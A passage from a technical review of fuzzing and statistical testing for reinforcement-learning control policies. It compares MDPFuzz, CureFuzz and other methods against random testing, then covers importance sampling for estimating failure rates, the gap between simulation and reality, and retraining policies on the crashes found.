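### The tie in Lunar Lander

In Lunar Lander, all three methods found about the same number of failures. Mazouni and Gotlieb mapped 4 million starting pushes and found that failures were concentrated in certain regions, including one corner. A good search should have found those regions and kept testing there. The map contradicted their first suspicion, that failures were spread too evenly for a search to help. They see the tie as a sign of the limits of searching by mutation, but did not investigate further.

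The fuzzers may have had a small advantage over random testing that was lost in chance variation. The policy fails in about 0.5% of cases, so random testing would find about 25 failures in 5,000 tests, give or take 5. If the fuzzers had found failures at a 20% higher rate than random testing after the initial sampling, they would have found about 29, which is within the normal variation of a single run.

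The reward may also have been a poor guide. A stronger push can force the policy to use more fuel, which lowers the reward even if the landing is safe. The fuzzer would then keep scenarios that burn more fuel but are not dangerous. Guidance can work in this environment, though, since MAP-Elites found failures in far more behaviour cells than random testing did.

### Six methods under the same conditions

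Kang and colleagues made the most thorough comparison, running five fuzzers and random testing on the same hardware, five times each for twelve hours. The crash counts include only failures that the validation policy avoided, and they include timeouts in Mountain Car and CARLA. The spread is the standard deviation of the crash count as a percentage of its average.

| Task | Method | Tests | Crashes | Spread | Yield |
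|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Random testing | 626,885 | 5,731 | 2.7% | 0.91% |
| | MDPFuzz | 446,376 | 5,861 | 1.8% | 1.31% |
| | CureFuzz | 86,480 | 1,045 | 2.0% | 1.21% |
| | Diffusion | 247,001 | 1,210 | 3.3% | 0.49% |
| | SeqDivFuzz | 86,868 | 1,048 | 3.7% | 1.21% |
| | Quality-diversity | 453,012 | 5,455 | 1.6% | 1.20% |
| BipedalWalker | Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 0.9% | 1.81% |
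| | MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 9.1% | 3.32% |
| | CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 0.0% | 1.14% |
| | Diffusion | 100,906 | 1,050 | 4.6% | 1.04% |
| | SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 7.2% | 1.32% |
| | Quality-diversity | 131,919 | 7,330 | 3.4% | 5.56% |
| CARLA | Random testing | 2,377 | 157 | 4.5% | 6.61% |
| | MDPFuzz | 1,909 | 291 | 55.1% | 15.19% |
| | CureFuzz | 2,217 | 140 | 41.6% | 6.33% |
| | Diffusion | 2,380 | 188 | 9.4% | 7.92% |
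| | SeqDivFuzz | 2,067 | 77 | 66.9% | 3.81% |
| | Quality-diversity | 2,175 | 195 | 68.2% | 9.02% |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in every environment. Random testing came second in Mountain Car and BipedalWalker and fourth in CARLA, and it found more crashes than CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz in all three.

In BipedalWalker, quality-diversity search found the most crashes per test, but MDPFuzz found more crashes in total because it ran almost three times as many tests. Random testing ran the most tests but found too few crashes per test to match MDPFuzz's total.

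### Which version of MDPFuzz won

Kang and colleagues describe MDPFuzz as a fuzzer guided by Gaussian mixtures. They say they used its updated version because the replication found that simpler guidance often works better, but they don't say whether they switched on the density model.

MDPFuzz's speed suggests that its density model was off. In BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz took 0.12 seconds per test, including the episode, while random testing took 0.10 seconds. He and colleagues had measured almost a second of analysis per test for the version with the density model, and in the replication the model more than doubled the total running time. Faster hardware and code could explain some of the gap, but an overhead of 0.02 seconds leaves little time for hundreds of density calculations.

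The most successful fuzzer in the comparison was therefore probably MDPFuzz without its density model. If so, the result supports guided search but not the density model, the feature for which MDPFuzz is known. The missing model would also explain why MDPFuzz beat CureFuzz here after losing to it in He and colleagues' experiments.

### CureFuzz's 1,000 crashes

CureFuzz's crash total in BipedalWalker equals the number of its initial seeds, which suggests that the corpus size limited the count. If crashes occurred independently, a count of about 1,000 would vary by roughly 3% from run to run, but the spread was 0.0%.

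Another result supports the idea of a ceiling. When Kang and colleagues later repeated the test before and after retraining the policy, CureFuzz found 804 crashes both times, although most other fuzzers' counts changed. Since CureFuzz's count stayed the same after the policy changed, it is unlikely to measure the policy's weaknesses.

In Mountain Car, CureFuzz found 1,045 crashes from 10,000 initial seeds before it stopped. In CARLA, it found 140 from 100, so the limit on crashes cannot be one per initial seed in every environment. New seeds added to the corpus during the search could explain the CARLA figure.

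In BipedalWalker, then, the crash total is a poor measure of how well CureFuzz's guidance works. CureFuzz's yield of 1.14% is also an imperfect measure, because it would fall if seeds that crash easily left the corpus first and later tests had to use harder ones. CARLA allows a fairer comparison because CureFuzz did not run out of seeds there, and its results were about the same as those of random testing.

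### How certain the leads are

Kang and colleagues report that MDPFuzz's lead over all other methods is statistically significant. However, they give one overall ranking for the three environments, so the result doesn't establish a lead in each environment.

The published averages and spreads allow a rough check of whether chance could explain a difference between methods. The standard error of a difference is how much it would typically vary if the experiment were repeated. With five runs per method, a difference should be nearly three times its standard error before chance is unlikely to explain it.

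In BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz found 3,919 more crashes than random testing, a difference eight times its standard error and so very unlikely to be due to chance. In Mountain Car, it found 130 more, which is only about 1.6 times the standard error of that difference.

In CARLA, MDPFuzz found an average of 134 more crashes than random testing, or 85% more, but its runs varied so much that the lead is only 1.9 times its standard error. Quality-diversity search's lead of 38 crashes is even less certain because it is smaller than its standard error. The diffusion method has the most reliable lead. It found only 31 more crashes than random testing, but its runs were consistent, and the lead is 3.6 times its standard error.

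This variation matters to a tester who can run only one CARLA campaign. Random testing typically finds about 150 to 165 failures per run, while MDPFuzz may find more than 400 in one run and fewer than random testing in another.

### Early and late crashes

Kang and colleagues also measured the area under each method's discovery curve. Dividing this area by the number of crashes and subtracting the result from twelve hours gives the average time at which a method found its crashes. For a method that finds crashes at a steady pace, that average should be six hours.

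| Method | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 6.0 hours | 6.0 hours |
| MDPFuzz | 5.5 hours | 6.4 hours |
| Quality-diversity | 4.6 hours | 6.9 hours |

In BipedalWalker, quality-diversity search found many of its crashes early and then slowed down. It would therefore do better against random testing in a shorter campaign, even though it fell behind over twelve hours.

In CARLA, both guided methods found more crashes in the second half of the twelve-hour runs than in the first. Each run allows only about 2,000 tests, and the search may need hundreds to build a useful corpus. A shorter run would probably reduce the advantage of guidance, and a longer one might increase it. The CARLA times are less certain than those for BipedalWalker because results vary widely between runs.

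### Whether guidance finds more varied crashes

A search that finds fewer crashes could still be valuable if it finds more kinds of crashes. The table gives the average number of clusters Kang and colleagues found among the starting situations and trajectories of each method's crashes.

| Method | BipedalWalker, starts | BipedalWalker, trajectories | CARLA, starts | CARLA, trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
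| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| Diffusion | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| Quality-diversity | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

In Mountain Car, all methods produced between 2.0 and 2.8 trajectory clusters, so the cluster count hardly separates them. In BipedalWalker, random testing produced almost as many clusters as the search designed for variety, and the difference is well within the spread between runs. In CARLA, random testing produced more clusters than MDPFuzz and quality-diversity search. This is plausible because a search that returns to promising seeds, unlike random testing, will often find variations of the same crash.

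Kang and colleagues single out SeqDivFuzz for the diversity of its crashes. In BipedalWalker, this holds only for the starting situations. Across all three environments, their statistical test puts SeqDivFuzz in the lower of two groups for trajectory diversity and random testing in the upper one.

In their replication, Mazouni and Gotlieb projected the failing scenarios onto two-dimensional maps. In four of the seven tasks, the failures from the two fuzzers and random testing were spread similarly. In CARLA and Coop Navi, random testing found failures over a wide area, while the fuzzers concentrated on clusters that random testing covered less well. In ACAS Xu, each method found some failures that the others missed. Such maps can distort distances, especially when they compress 406 numbers into two, but they suggest that a fuzzer sometimes finds failures that random testing would rarely find.

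Kang and colleagues found almost no overlap between the starting conditions from which different methods produced crashes, and they recommend combining several fuzzers. The low overlap is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because if they compared exact starting conditions, even two runs of the same fuzzer would overlap little in a large or continuous space. Comparing repeated runs of one method would show how much of the difference is due to the method.

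### Learning to interfere with a drive

The fuzzers described so far choose only the starting situation. Another approach trains a second agent to change the surroundings while the car is driving. This should make guidance more effective, because the tester can respond to what the policy does. *Reinforcement learning for online testing of autonomous driving systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) examines one such method, MORLOT, which Haq and colleagues introduced in 2023.

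MORLOT tests a driving policy in CARLA on three short routes. At each step, it makes one of 17 small changes to the vehicle in front, a pedestrian or the weather. The goal is to make the policy violate six requirements: staying in its lane, avoiding three kinds of collision, finishing the route and obeying red lights. MORLOT learns the expected reward of each change in each state and stores it in a table. The random baseline chooses among the same kinds of changes at random.

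Haq and colleagues had reported that MORLOT beat this baseline, but Giamattei and colleagues found that a setting in the code had put random testing at a disadvantage. MORLOT used the simulator's collision sensors, while by default the random baseline used the distance between the centres of two objects. That distance can stay above zero when two cars touch, so the baseline missed many collisions. Giamattei and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 four-hour runs per method and route. The table gives the average number of violations per run.

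| Route | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, distances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the sensors on, MORLOT and random testing did not differ significantly in the share of requirements violated. On the left turn, the random baseline produced 9.2 collisions per run with the vehicle in front when it used the sensors and none when it used only distances.

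MORLOT learned very little because it almost never reached the same state twice. Each state consists of 19 continuous numbers, and MORLOT's lookup table stores even slightly different values as separate states. It also spent much of its time trying to cause collisions with fixed objects such as traffic signs, because being near them earned a high reward even though these collisions almost never happened.

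Giamattei and colleagues then replaced the table with a neural network, which can recognise similar states, and gave it the single goal of causing a collision with the vehicle in front. This agent caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight route and the right turn, but fewer on the left turn.

On the left turn, guided search did worse than random testing. The agent earned a reward for reducing the distance between the two cars, plus a very large reward for a collision. It learned to steer the front vehicle closer to the tested car, but on this route that rarely led to a collision. Giamattei and colleagues observed that in the random runs the front vehicle mostly drove straight on, because only 4 of the 17 actions affected its movement and these often cancelled each other out. It then hit an obstacle at the start of the curve and blocked the lane, and the tested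 car ran into it.

### When guidance pays

Guidance pays when it raises the yield by more than it reduces the number of tests. If an episode takes *e* seconds and guidance adds an average of *g* seconds per test, a guided search finds more crashes than random testing in the same time when

guided yield / random yield > 1 + g/e

The added time *g* includes any second episodes run to measure sensitivity. In the 2026 comparison, the required ratio is the number of random tests divided by the number of guided tests.

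| Task | Method | Yield ratio needed | Yield ratio achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | MDPFuzz | 1.40 | 1.44 |
| Mountain Car | Quality-diversity | 1.38 | 1.32 |
| BipedalWalker | MDPFuzz | 1.24 | 1.83 |
| BipedalWalker | Quality-diversity | 3.37 | 3.07 |
| CARLA | MDPFuzz | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| CARLA | Quality-diversity | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| CARLA | Diffusion | 1.00 | 1.20 |

Quality-diversity search tripled the yield per episode in BipedalWalker but still found fewer failures per second, because it added about 0.23 seconds to episodes that take only 0.1 seconds. The same delay would hardly matter in CARLA, where an episode takes 18 seconds. Yield per episode is therefore the better basis for choosing a method in a slow simulator, and even elaborate guidance can be worthwhile there. Random testing or ablated MDPFuzz is the better starting point when the simulator is fast.

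A short pilot can replace much of this guesswork. The tester runs random testing for an hour to measure its speed and yield, then measures the guided fuzzer for an hour once its initial sampling is finished. If the guided fuzzer doesn't reach the required ratio, the tester can continue with random testing. In CARLA, the pilot would have to be longer, because an hour allows only about 200 tests.

These experiments provide little evidence about very reliable policies, for which guidance would be most useful. The policies in the 2026 comparison failed in 1.1% to 7.2% of random scenarios. If a driving policy failed once in 100,000 scenarios, random testing at the speed measured in CARLA would need about three weeks to find one crash. A guided search could in principle find one sooner by following falling rewards, but only if low rewards lead towards crashes. The fuzzers did no better than random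 testing on Lunar Lander, which had the lowest failure rate that Mazouni and Gotlieb reported (0.5%).

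## What a crash count says about the chance of failure

A guided fuzzer tests scenarios that are more dangerous than usual, so its crash yield does not show how often the policy would fail in use. In Kang and colleagues' CARLA experiments, MDPFuzz had a crash yield of 15% on a policy that failed in 7% of random scenarios.

The difference can be much larger for a reliable system. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck's software in a simulation where another vehicle cuts in front of the truck. They added noise to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position, and compared random noise with two guided searches.

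| How the noise was chosen | Episodes | Share ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2,000 | 0% |
| By a diffusion model retrained on the closest encounters | 300 | 3.1% |
| By a reinforcement-learning attacker | 300 | 94.6% |

All three figures describe the same truck software. The attacker reached 94.6% with noise sequences far less likely than the diffusion model's. Braking could not have prevented four of the diffusion model's nine collisions.

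### The failure rate depends on a distribution

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, define the failure rate as an average over the scenarios that a policy will meet:

p = Σ P(x) f(x)

P(x) is the probability of scenario *x*, and f(x) is the probability that the policy crashes when it starts from *x*. Suppose a car crashes in 1 in 1,000 wet drives and 1 in 100,000 dry ones. If 10% of drives are wet, it crashes about 1.1 times in 10,000 drives. In a city where half of all drives are wet, the same car crashes about 5 times in 10,000.

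Someone therefore has to choose P, and often chooses it for convenience. For a simulated humanoid, Uesato and colleagues took starting poses from the successful runs of another trained policy, so every start was survivable. Warner and colleagues instead assumed the largest position errors a sensor specification allows. They argue that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe as their tests suggest, so a failure rate based on this choice would be a cautious upper estimate.

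A policy that is reliable under one set of test conditions can be unreliable under another. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, examined a controller for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees. The controller had succeeded in 90% of trials under its training conditions of dry asphalt and a single starting state. They then ran 1,152 simulated trials, one for each combination of six settings, including the weather and the waiting time before the manoeuvre. The car completed the turn in 18.7% of trials, and in 16.9% it was also stable enough at the end to resume normal driving.

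The grid gives every combination of settings equal weight, however rare it is on real roads, so the second figure isn't the controller's failure rate there either. Two of the six settings are the thresholds at which the controller moves to its next phase, so part of the drop comes from altering the controller.

### What random testing can establish

If a tester draws *N* scenarios independently from the chosen distribution, the probability that the policy passes every test is

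(1 − p)^N

If a policy fails in one of every 10,000 scenarios, 1,000 tests have about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding no failures. Even with 10,000 tests, the chance is 37%.

The same formula gives an upper limit on *p* after a campaign without failures. The tester looks for the failure rate at which *N* passes in a row would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

N · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

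For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/N, and the failure rate is below this value with 95% confidence. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs, so at that confidence its failure rate is below 0.15%, which still allows one collision in about 670 such manoeuvres. A validation policy that never fails in 1,000 random scenarios may have a failure rate of up to 0.3%.

Measuring a failure rate takes more tests than bounding it, because the tester needs failures to count. The random error in a count of *k* failures is about √k, so limiting the error to 10% requires about 100 failures. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) calculate that this would take about 280,000 random episodes for a four-legged robot that fails in 3.6 of 10,000 episodes. At CARLA's 18 seconds per episode, that many episodes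 would take 58 days.

Uesato and colleagues imagine a car manufacturer for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the 3/N rule, the manufacturer would need 300 million miles without an accident to show that the car is safe enough, and might have to start again after changing the software.

The rule does not apply to a guided fuzzer that finds no crashes, because its scenarios are not independent draws from P. A clean result after 100,000 guided tests is encouraging, but it doesn't give a numerical limit on the failure rate.

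### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes it possible to search dangerous regions and still estimate the failure rate. The tester draws scenarios from a second distribution, *q*, which favours dangerous ones, and corrects for this afterwards. The correction comes from multiplying and dividing by q(x):

p = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) · [P(x)/q(x)] · f(x)

The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn from *q*, so the tester can estimate it by running *N* such scenarios, adding up the weights P(x)/q(x) of those that crash, and dividing by *N*.

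Suppose there are two types of scenario:

| Scenario | Share in reality, P | Chance of a crash, f | Share in testing, q | Weight, P/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 99% | 0% | 50% | 1.98 |
| Close cut-in | 1% | 2% | 50% | 0.02 |

The true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.02, or 2 in 10,000. In 1,000 random tests, the tester would probably see no crash. In 1,000 tests from *q*, about 500 are cut-ins, and 10 of those crash. That means 1% of the tests crash, but each crash has a weight of only 0.02, so the estimate is 10 × 0.02 / 1,000, again 2 in 10,000.

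The method fails if *q* gives too little probability to a region where the policy crashes. Suppose that 0.1% of real scenarios involve fog at night, and that the policy crashes in half of them. These crashes add 5 in 10,000 to the failure rate of 2 in 10,000 from all other scenarios, so the true rate is 7 in 10,000. If *q* never produces fog, the estimate stays at 2 in 10,000, and the error can't be detected from the results.

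Including fog in a very small share of tests hardly helps. If *q* produces fog in 0.01% of tests, each fog crash has a weight of 10. About 95% of campaigns with 1,000 tests will see no fog crashes and estimate a crash rate of about 2 in 10,000. In most of the others, a single fog crash raises the estimate to about 102 in 10,000, almost 15 times the true rate. The estimates average to the true rate over many campaigns, even though almost every individual estimate is badly wrong. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

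A common safeguard is to draw a fixed share ε of the tests from P itself, which keeps every weight at or below 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, fog would make up at least 0.01% of tests, which is its share in the example. A long enough campaign will then find the fog crashes, but 1,000 tests are still too few.

### Learning from weaker policies

To choose a good *q*, the tester has to know roughly where the policy fails. Uesato and colleagues proposed learning this from weaker versions of the same policy. Their humanoid policy, which had to stay standing, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Training it had taken only about 300,000 episodes, so collecting enough falls to train a failure predictor would have taken longer than training the policy.

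Earlier versions of the policy had fallen much more often, and the training records already contained those falls. Uesato and colleagues used the records to train a network that predicts the chance of a crash from three inputs: the starting situation, the stage of training, and the amount of random noise in the policy's actions. With the last two inputs set to the finished policy's values, the network's output estimates f(x).

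They tested the idea on the humanoid and on a car in the driving simulator TORCS, where each scenario was a randomly generated track and a crash meant hitting a wall. To find a first failure, the program drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses, predicted the risk of each, and ran the policy only on the riskiest. It repeated this until the policy failed.

| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
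| First failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| First failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows give medians over five policies. The search time for the humanoid fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The last two rows give the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% probability.

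To estimate the rate, the program draws random scenarios and accepts each with probability √f(x). It runs the policy on each accepted scenario, scoring a crash as 1/√f(x) and any other outcome as 0. It then multiplies the average score by the average of √f(x) over random scenarios, which requires predictions but no further episodes. Using the square root minimises the random error when crashes depend partly on chance. It also means that a scenario with 100 times the predicted chance of a crash is only ten times as likely to be accepted.

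On the humanoid, the predictor made searching for a crash more than 3,000 times as efficient, but it made estimating the failure rate only 34 times as efficient. A search can stop after one crash of any kind, while an estimate has to include every important kind of failure in the right proportion. Uesato and colleagues take the accuracy of their estimates as evidence that the predictor did not leave any region badly undersampled. They could check that accuracy because they had measured the humanoid's true failure rate with 20 million random episodes, which would be impractical for an ordinary tester.

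They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different stages of training. After about 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 versions had never failed, so random testing could not rank them. The version chosen using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the last version was not necessarily the most reliable.

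The method assumes that weak and strong policies fail in similar ways. In the simplest case, f(x) is the product of two factors, the difficulty of the scenario and the weakness of the policy. The predictor can then misjudge the policy's overall weakness without harm, because the error changes all predictions by the same factor and cancels out. But early versions of a walking policy might fall because they lose their balance, while the final version falls only when its new, faster stride makes it trip on a step. The training records would then contain no such falls, and the predictor might rate stairs as safe.

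Uesato and colleagues point to some protection against this. A predictor trained on weaker policies tends to overestimate risk, and the humanoid predictor assigns higher risk to unfamiliar poses. They also suggest running random testing in parallel and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't help with a new kind of failure too rare for random testing to find. The method also needs the training records, which a customer who can only run the policy does not have.

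### Later work on rare failures

He, Tian and colleagues also use a learned risk score to choose test scenarios, but they train it on the outcomes of the policy they want to improve. For the four-legged robot crossing uneven ground in a simulator, they ran about 120,000 episodes with importance sampling, and at least 681 ended in failure. After weighting, the estimated failure rate was 3.58 in 10,000, so the same number of random tests would have produced about 43 failures.

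He, Tian and colleagues used the same method for a physical robot arm that places a banana on a plate. In 50 trials, the estimated failure rate was 11%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 17%. The weights were so uneven that the trials carried only about as much information as 12 equally weighted trials (an effective sample size of 12.4). The interval doesn't include uncertainty in the risk score. They use the same score to select training and evaluation scenarios, so a kind of failure that the score underestimates will be rare in both.

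Long episodes cause another problem if the tester adds disturbances at every step. The weight of an episode is the product of the weights of its steps, so it can become very large or very small. After 100 steps, weights of 1.1 multiply to almost 14,000 and weights of 0.9 to less than 0.00003. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) lets *q* depend on the current state, so that the tester can add disturbances where they matter. On four simulated systems, this gave more accurate estimates than random testing and earlier forms of importance sampling. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops error bounds that hold for a limited number of tests.

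### Why a fuzzer's crashes usually cannot be reweighted

Weighting the crashes found by MDPFuzz or CureFuzz in the same way would require both P(x) and q(x) for every crash. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) points out that realistic tests of autonomous systems rarely come with an explicit reference distribution, so even P(x) is often missing.

For a fuzzer, q(x) is the probability that it would test scenario *x* at that point in the campaign:

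q(x) = Σ (chance of selecting seed s) · (chance that a mutation turns s into x)

These probabilities change after every test, because the corpus grows and, in CureFuzz, the predictor learns. A program could record them all, so adaptation alone doesn't rule out reweighting. Small mutations are a greater obstacle because they leave most scenarios out of reach. Suppose a scenario consists of ten numbers between 0 and 1, and a mutation shifts each by at most 0.05. One seed can then reach at most 0.1¹⁰ of the scenario space, and 1,000 seeds can reach at most a ten-millionth. Everywhere else q(x) is zero, as it was for fog in the example, so reweighting can't correct for the scenarios that the fuzzer could not have tested.

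The simplest solution is to estimate the failure rate from a separate set of random tests. A tester could also train a risk predictor on the fuzzer's episodes and use it to accept or reject random scenarios, as Uesato and colleagues do. The fuzzer would then help choose *q*, but its crashes would not be counted in the estimate.

### Estimating undiscovered failures

Software researchers face a similar question when a fuzzing campaign ends: how likely is it that more testing would have found something new? In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme borrows an answer from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have yet to see. Each test input belongs to a species, for example the path it takes through the program. The Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes, gives the chance that the next test will reveal a new species:

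chance of a new species ≈ number of species seen exactly once / number of tests

A developer could estimate a policy's risk from unknown kinds of crash by testing it on random scenarios. Suppose 10,000 scenarios lead to 40 crashes, of which 30 are rear-end collisions, 7 are collisions with a fence, and 3 are each of a different kind. The failure rate is about 0.4%. The chance that the next scenario leads to a new kind of crash is about the number of kinds seen only once divided by the number of scenarios, which is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. After repairing all five known kinds, the developer should therefore still expect roughly three crashes in 10,000 scenarios.

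This result depends on how the tester groups crashes. With a very fine grid, almost every crash is the only one of its kind, and the estimate approaches the full failure rate. The estimator also assumes that every test comes from the same distribution, which is true of random testing but not of a fuzzer that keeps returning to promising seeds.

Böhme defines the remaining risk for software security, where an attacker with a similar fuzzer might find what the tester missed. His roadmap, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), lists cases where the assumptions fail as an open problem. A car meets ordinary traffic rather than a fuzzer's mutations, so even a perfect estimate of what the fuzzer could still find would not be an estimate of the car's failure rate.

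### The gap between simulator and world

All these estimates describe failures in the simulator, and more simulated tests only make them more precise. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies and distinguishes false alarms, which are simulated failures that don't happen in reality, from false confidence, which arises when the simulator is easier than reality and misses real failures. It concludes that it is still unclear which differences between simulators and reality change test results.

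*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) measured both errors with a real car on a test track. The car had to turn right while a pedestrian hesitated in the road. Of 1,294 simulated scenarios, 2% were unsafe, meaning the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. The researchers repeated seven of the scenarios on the track with a dummy.

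| Result in simulation | Scenarios | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe | 5 | 15 | 1 (6.7%) |

One of the five unsafe runs ended with the car hitting the dummy. With only eight runs, the true share of simulated failures that recur on the track could be between about a quarter and nine-tenths. In the unsafe run in the second row, the distance was 1.94 metres on the track, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

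The second row can matter more than the first because safe scenarios are much more common. If the track results held for all the simulated scenarios, the unsafe 2% would contribute 1.25 percentage points to the real failure rate, and the safe 98% would contribute 6.5. The real rate would be almost 8%, about four times the simulated one. This is probably an overestimate, since Fremont and colleagues chose that safe scenario because it was close to unsafe ones. But even if only 1% of the safe scenarios were unsafe in reality, they would contribute almost as much as the simulated failures. A tester who takes only a fuzzer's crashes to the track can find the false alarms among them but will miss the scenarios that fail only in reality.

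Some simulated quantities are more trustworthy than others. In the J-turn study, the car's change of heading and sideways slip matched between CARLA and a real Mini Cooper, but the forces and body roll did not. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares how a small model car drove in simulation, in reality and in two mixtures of both. Differences in what the sensors recorded changed the car's behaviour more than differences in how it moved. Real camera images with virtual obstacles added came closest to reproducing the real failures. Policies that drive by camera may therefore be more affected by the gap between simulation and reality than those that receive exact positions.

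Unsafe behaviour caused by blatant hazards seems to carry over well from simulation to real robots. In tests reported in *RedVLA* (2026), researchers placed a knife on the object that a real robot arm was supposed to pick up, or cups in the arm's path. The unsafe behaviour they had found in simulation, such as grasping the knife, occurred in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) also reports that unsafe behaviour predicted by a video-generating model occurred with real props. A fuzzer's crashes often depend on much smaller details, such as the exact position of a vehicle, so they may recur less often in the real world.

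Simulators can also be good at comparing the general performance of policies. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between scores in its simulator and scores on real robots. This supports using a simulator to rank policies, but not to measure how often they crash, because the correlation would be 1 even if the simulator showed exactly half the true failure rate for every policy.

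## Using crashes to repair and monitor policies

Developers can use a fuzzer's crashes as training data, either to retrain the policy or to build a monitor that warns of a crash during operation. In the first repair experiments, the same fuzzer found more than 70% fewer crashes after retraining. But when Kang and colleagues also ran repaired policies on 1,000 random scenarios, none of their repairs clearly lowered the failure rate.

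### The repair loop

A repair usually has five steps:

1. Fuzz the policy and collect the trajectories that end in a crash.
2. Turn them into training data, either by labelling the states with better actions or by adding the recorded transitions (state, action, reward, next state) to the pool of experience from which the policy learns.
3. Mix in data from normal episodes, so that the policy doesn't forget how to handle ordinary situations.
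4. Fine-tune the policy, which means continuing its training for a short time on the mixture.
5. Fuzz the new policy and compare the number of crashes.

The choice in step 2 matters because a label specifies what the policy should do, while a recorded crash only shows what went wrong. When the walking robot falls, the 100-point penalty lowers the estimated value of its last actions and, after many updates, of earlier ones. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher estimates, but those may also be wrong, since the policy may never have tried these actions in the same states.

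Failures without corrections can harm a policy that learns by imitation. *LEAF* (2026) fine-tuned two robot policies on successful and failed runs, labeled each run with its outcome, and conditioned the policies on success at test time. Compared with training on successful runs alone, successes on 31 held-out test cases, with three attempts at each, fell from 7 to 2 for one policy and from 6 to 1 for the other. The total amount of training was the same, so the failed runs also displaced successful ones.

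### Two repairs of ACAS Xu

To repair the aircraft system, Pang and colleagues took 13,600 frames from crashes found by MDPFuzz, labelled each by hand with the action that would best avoid the collision, and added 13,600 frames from random encounters. After they fine-tuned the system on these frames, a second twelve-hour campaign found 29 crashes. The paper's text gives 139 crashes before the repair, while its results table gives 136. The size of the data set supports 136, because 136 crashes of 100 frames each make 13,600 frames. The reduction is 79% with either count.

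To check for side effects, they compared the average reward on 3,000 random starts that had not led to a crash, which was 30.73 before the repair and 30.74 afterwards. The repair therefore did not worsen overall performance in ordinary encounters, but a few new collisions might not show up in the average.

He and colleagues followed the same procedure with crashes from CureFuzz, using whichever of five campaigns had the median number of crashes. CureFuzz then found 55 crashes in the repaired system, which they report as a 73% reduction. That implies about 204 crashes before the repair, although the average over the five campaigns was 268.

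Both experiments used the same fuzzer to generate the training data and to test the repaired system. The system may therefore have learned to handle only the encounters that this fuzzer tends to produce. This is a real concern for ACAS Xu, where CureFuzz's 268 crashes fell into just 17 cells of the finest grid, so fixing a few types of encounter could eliminate most of the crashes. A convincing test of the repair needs scenarios from another source.

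### Six methods test each other's repairs

Kang and colleagues ran such a test on BipedalWalker. They chose it because Mountain Car is so simple that fine-tuning can overfit, and because retraining in CARLA would have taken over a month. They collected crashes from five fuzzers and from random testing, then made six repaired versions of the policy, one for each method. They then tested every version with all six methods for twelve hours.

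Each repair fine-tuned the policy on 10,000 transitions from crashes and 90,000 from its original training data, without labels for better actions. Each crash transition had 10 times the sampling weight of a normal one, so crash transitions made up about 53% of the samples. Fine-tuning took 50,000 small updates and no new simulator runs.

The table shows how the number of crashes changed compared with the original policy. Each row is a repaired version, and each column is the method used to test it.

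| Crashes used for repair | Random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | Diffusion | SeqDivFuzz | Quality-diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −24.5% | −0.2% | −7.9% | +15.3% | −51.2% |
| MDPFuzz | −10.7% | −19.5% | −0.7% | −9.1% | +23.5% | −59.3% |
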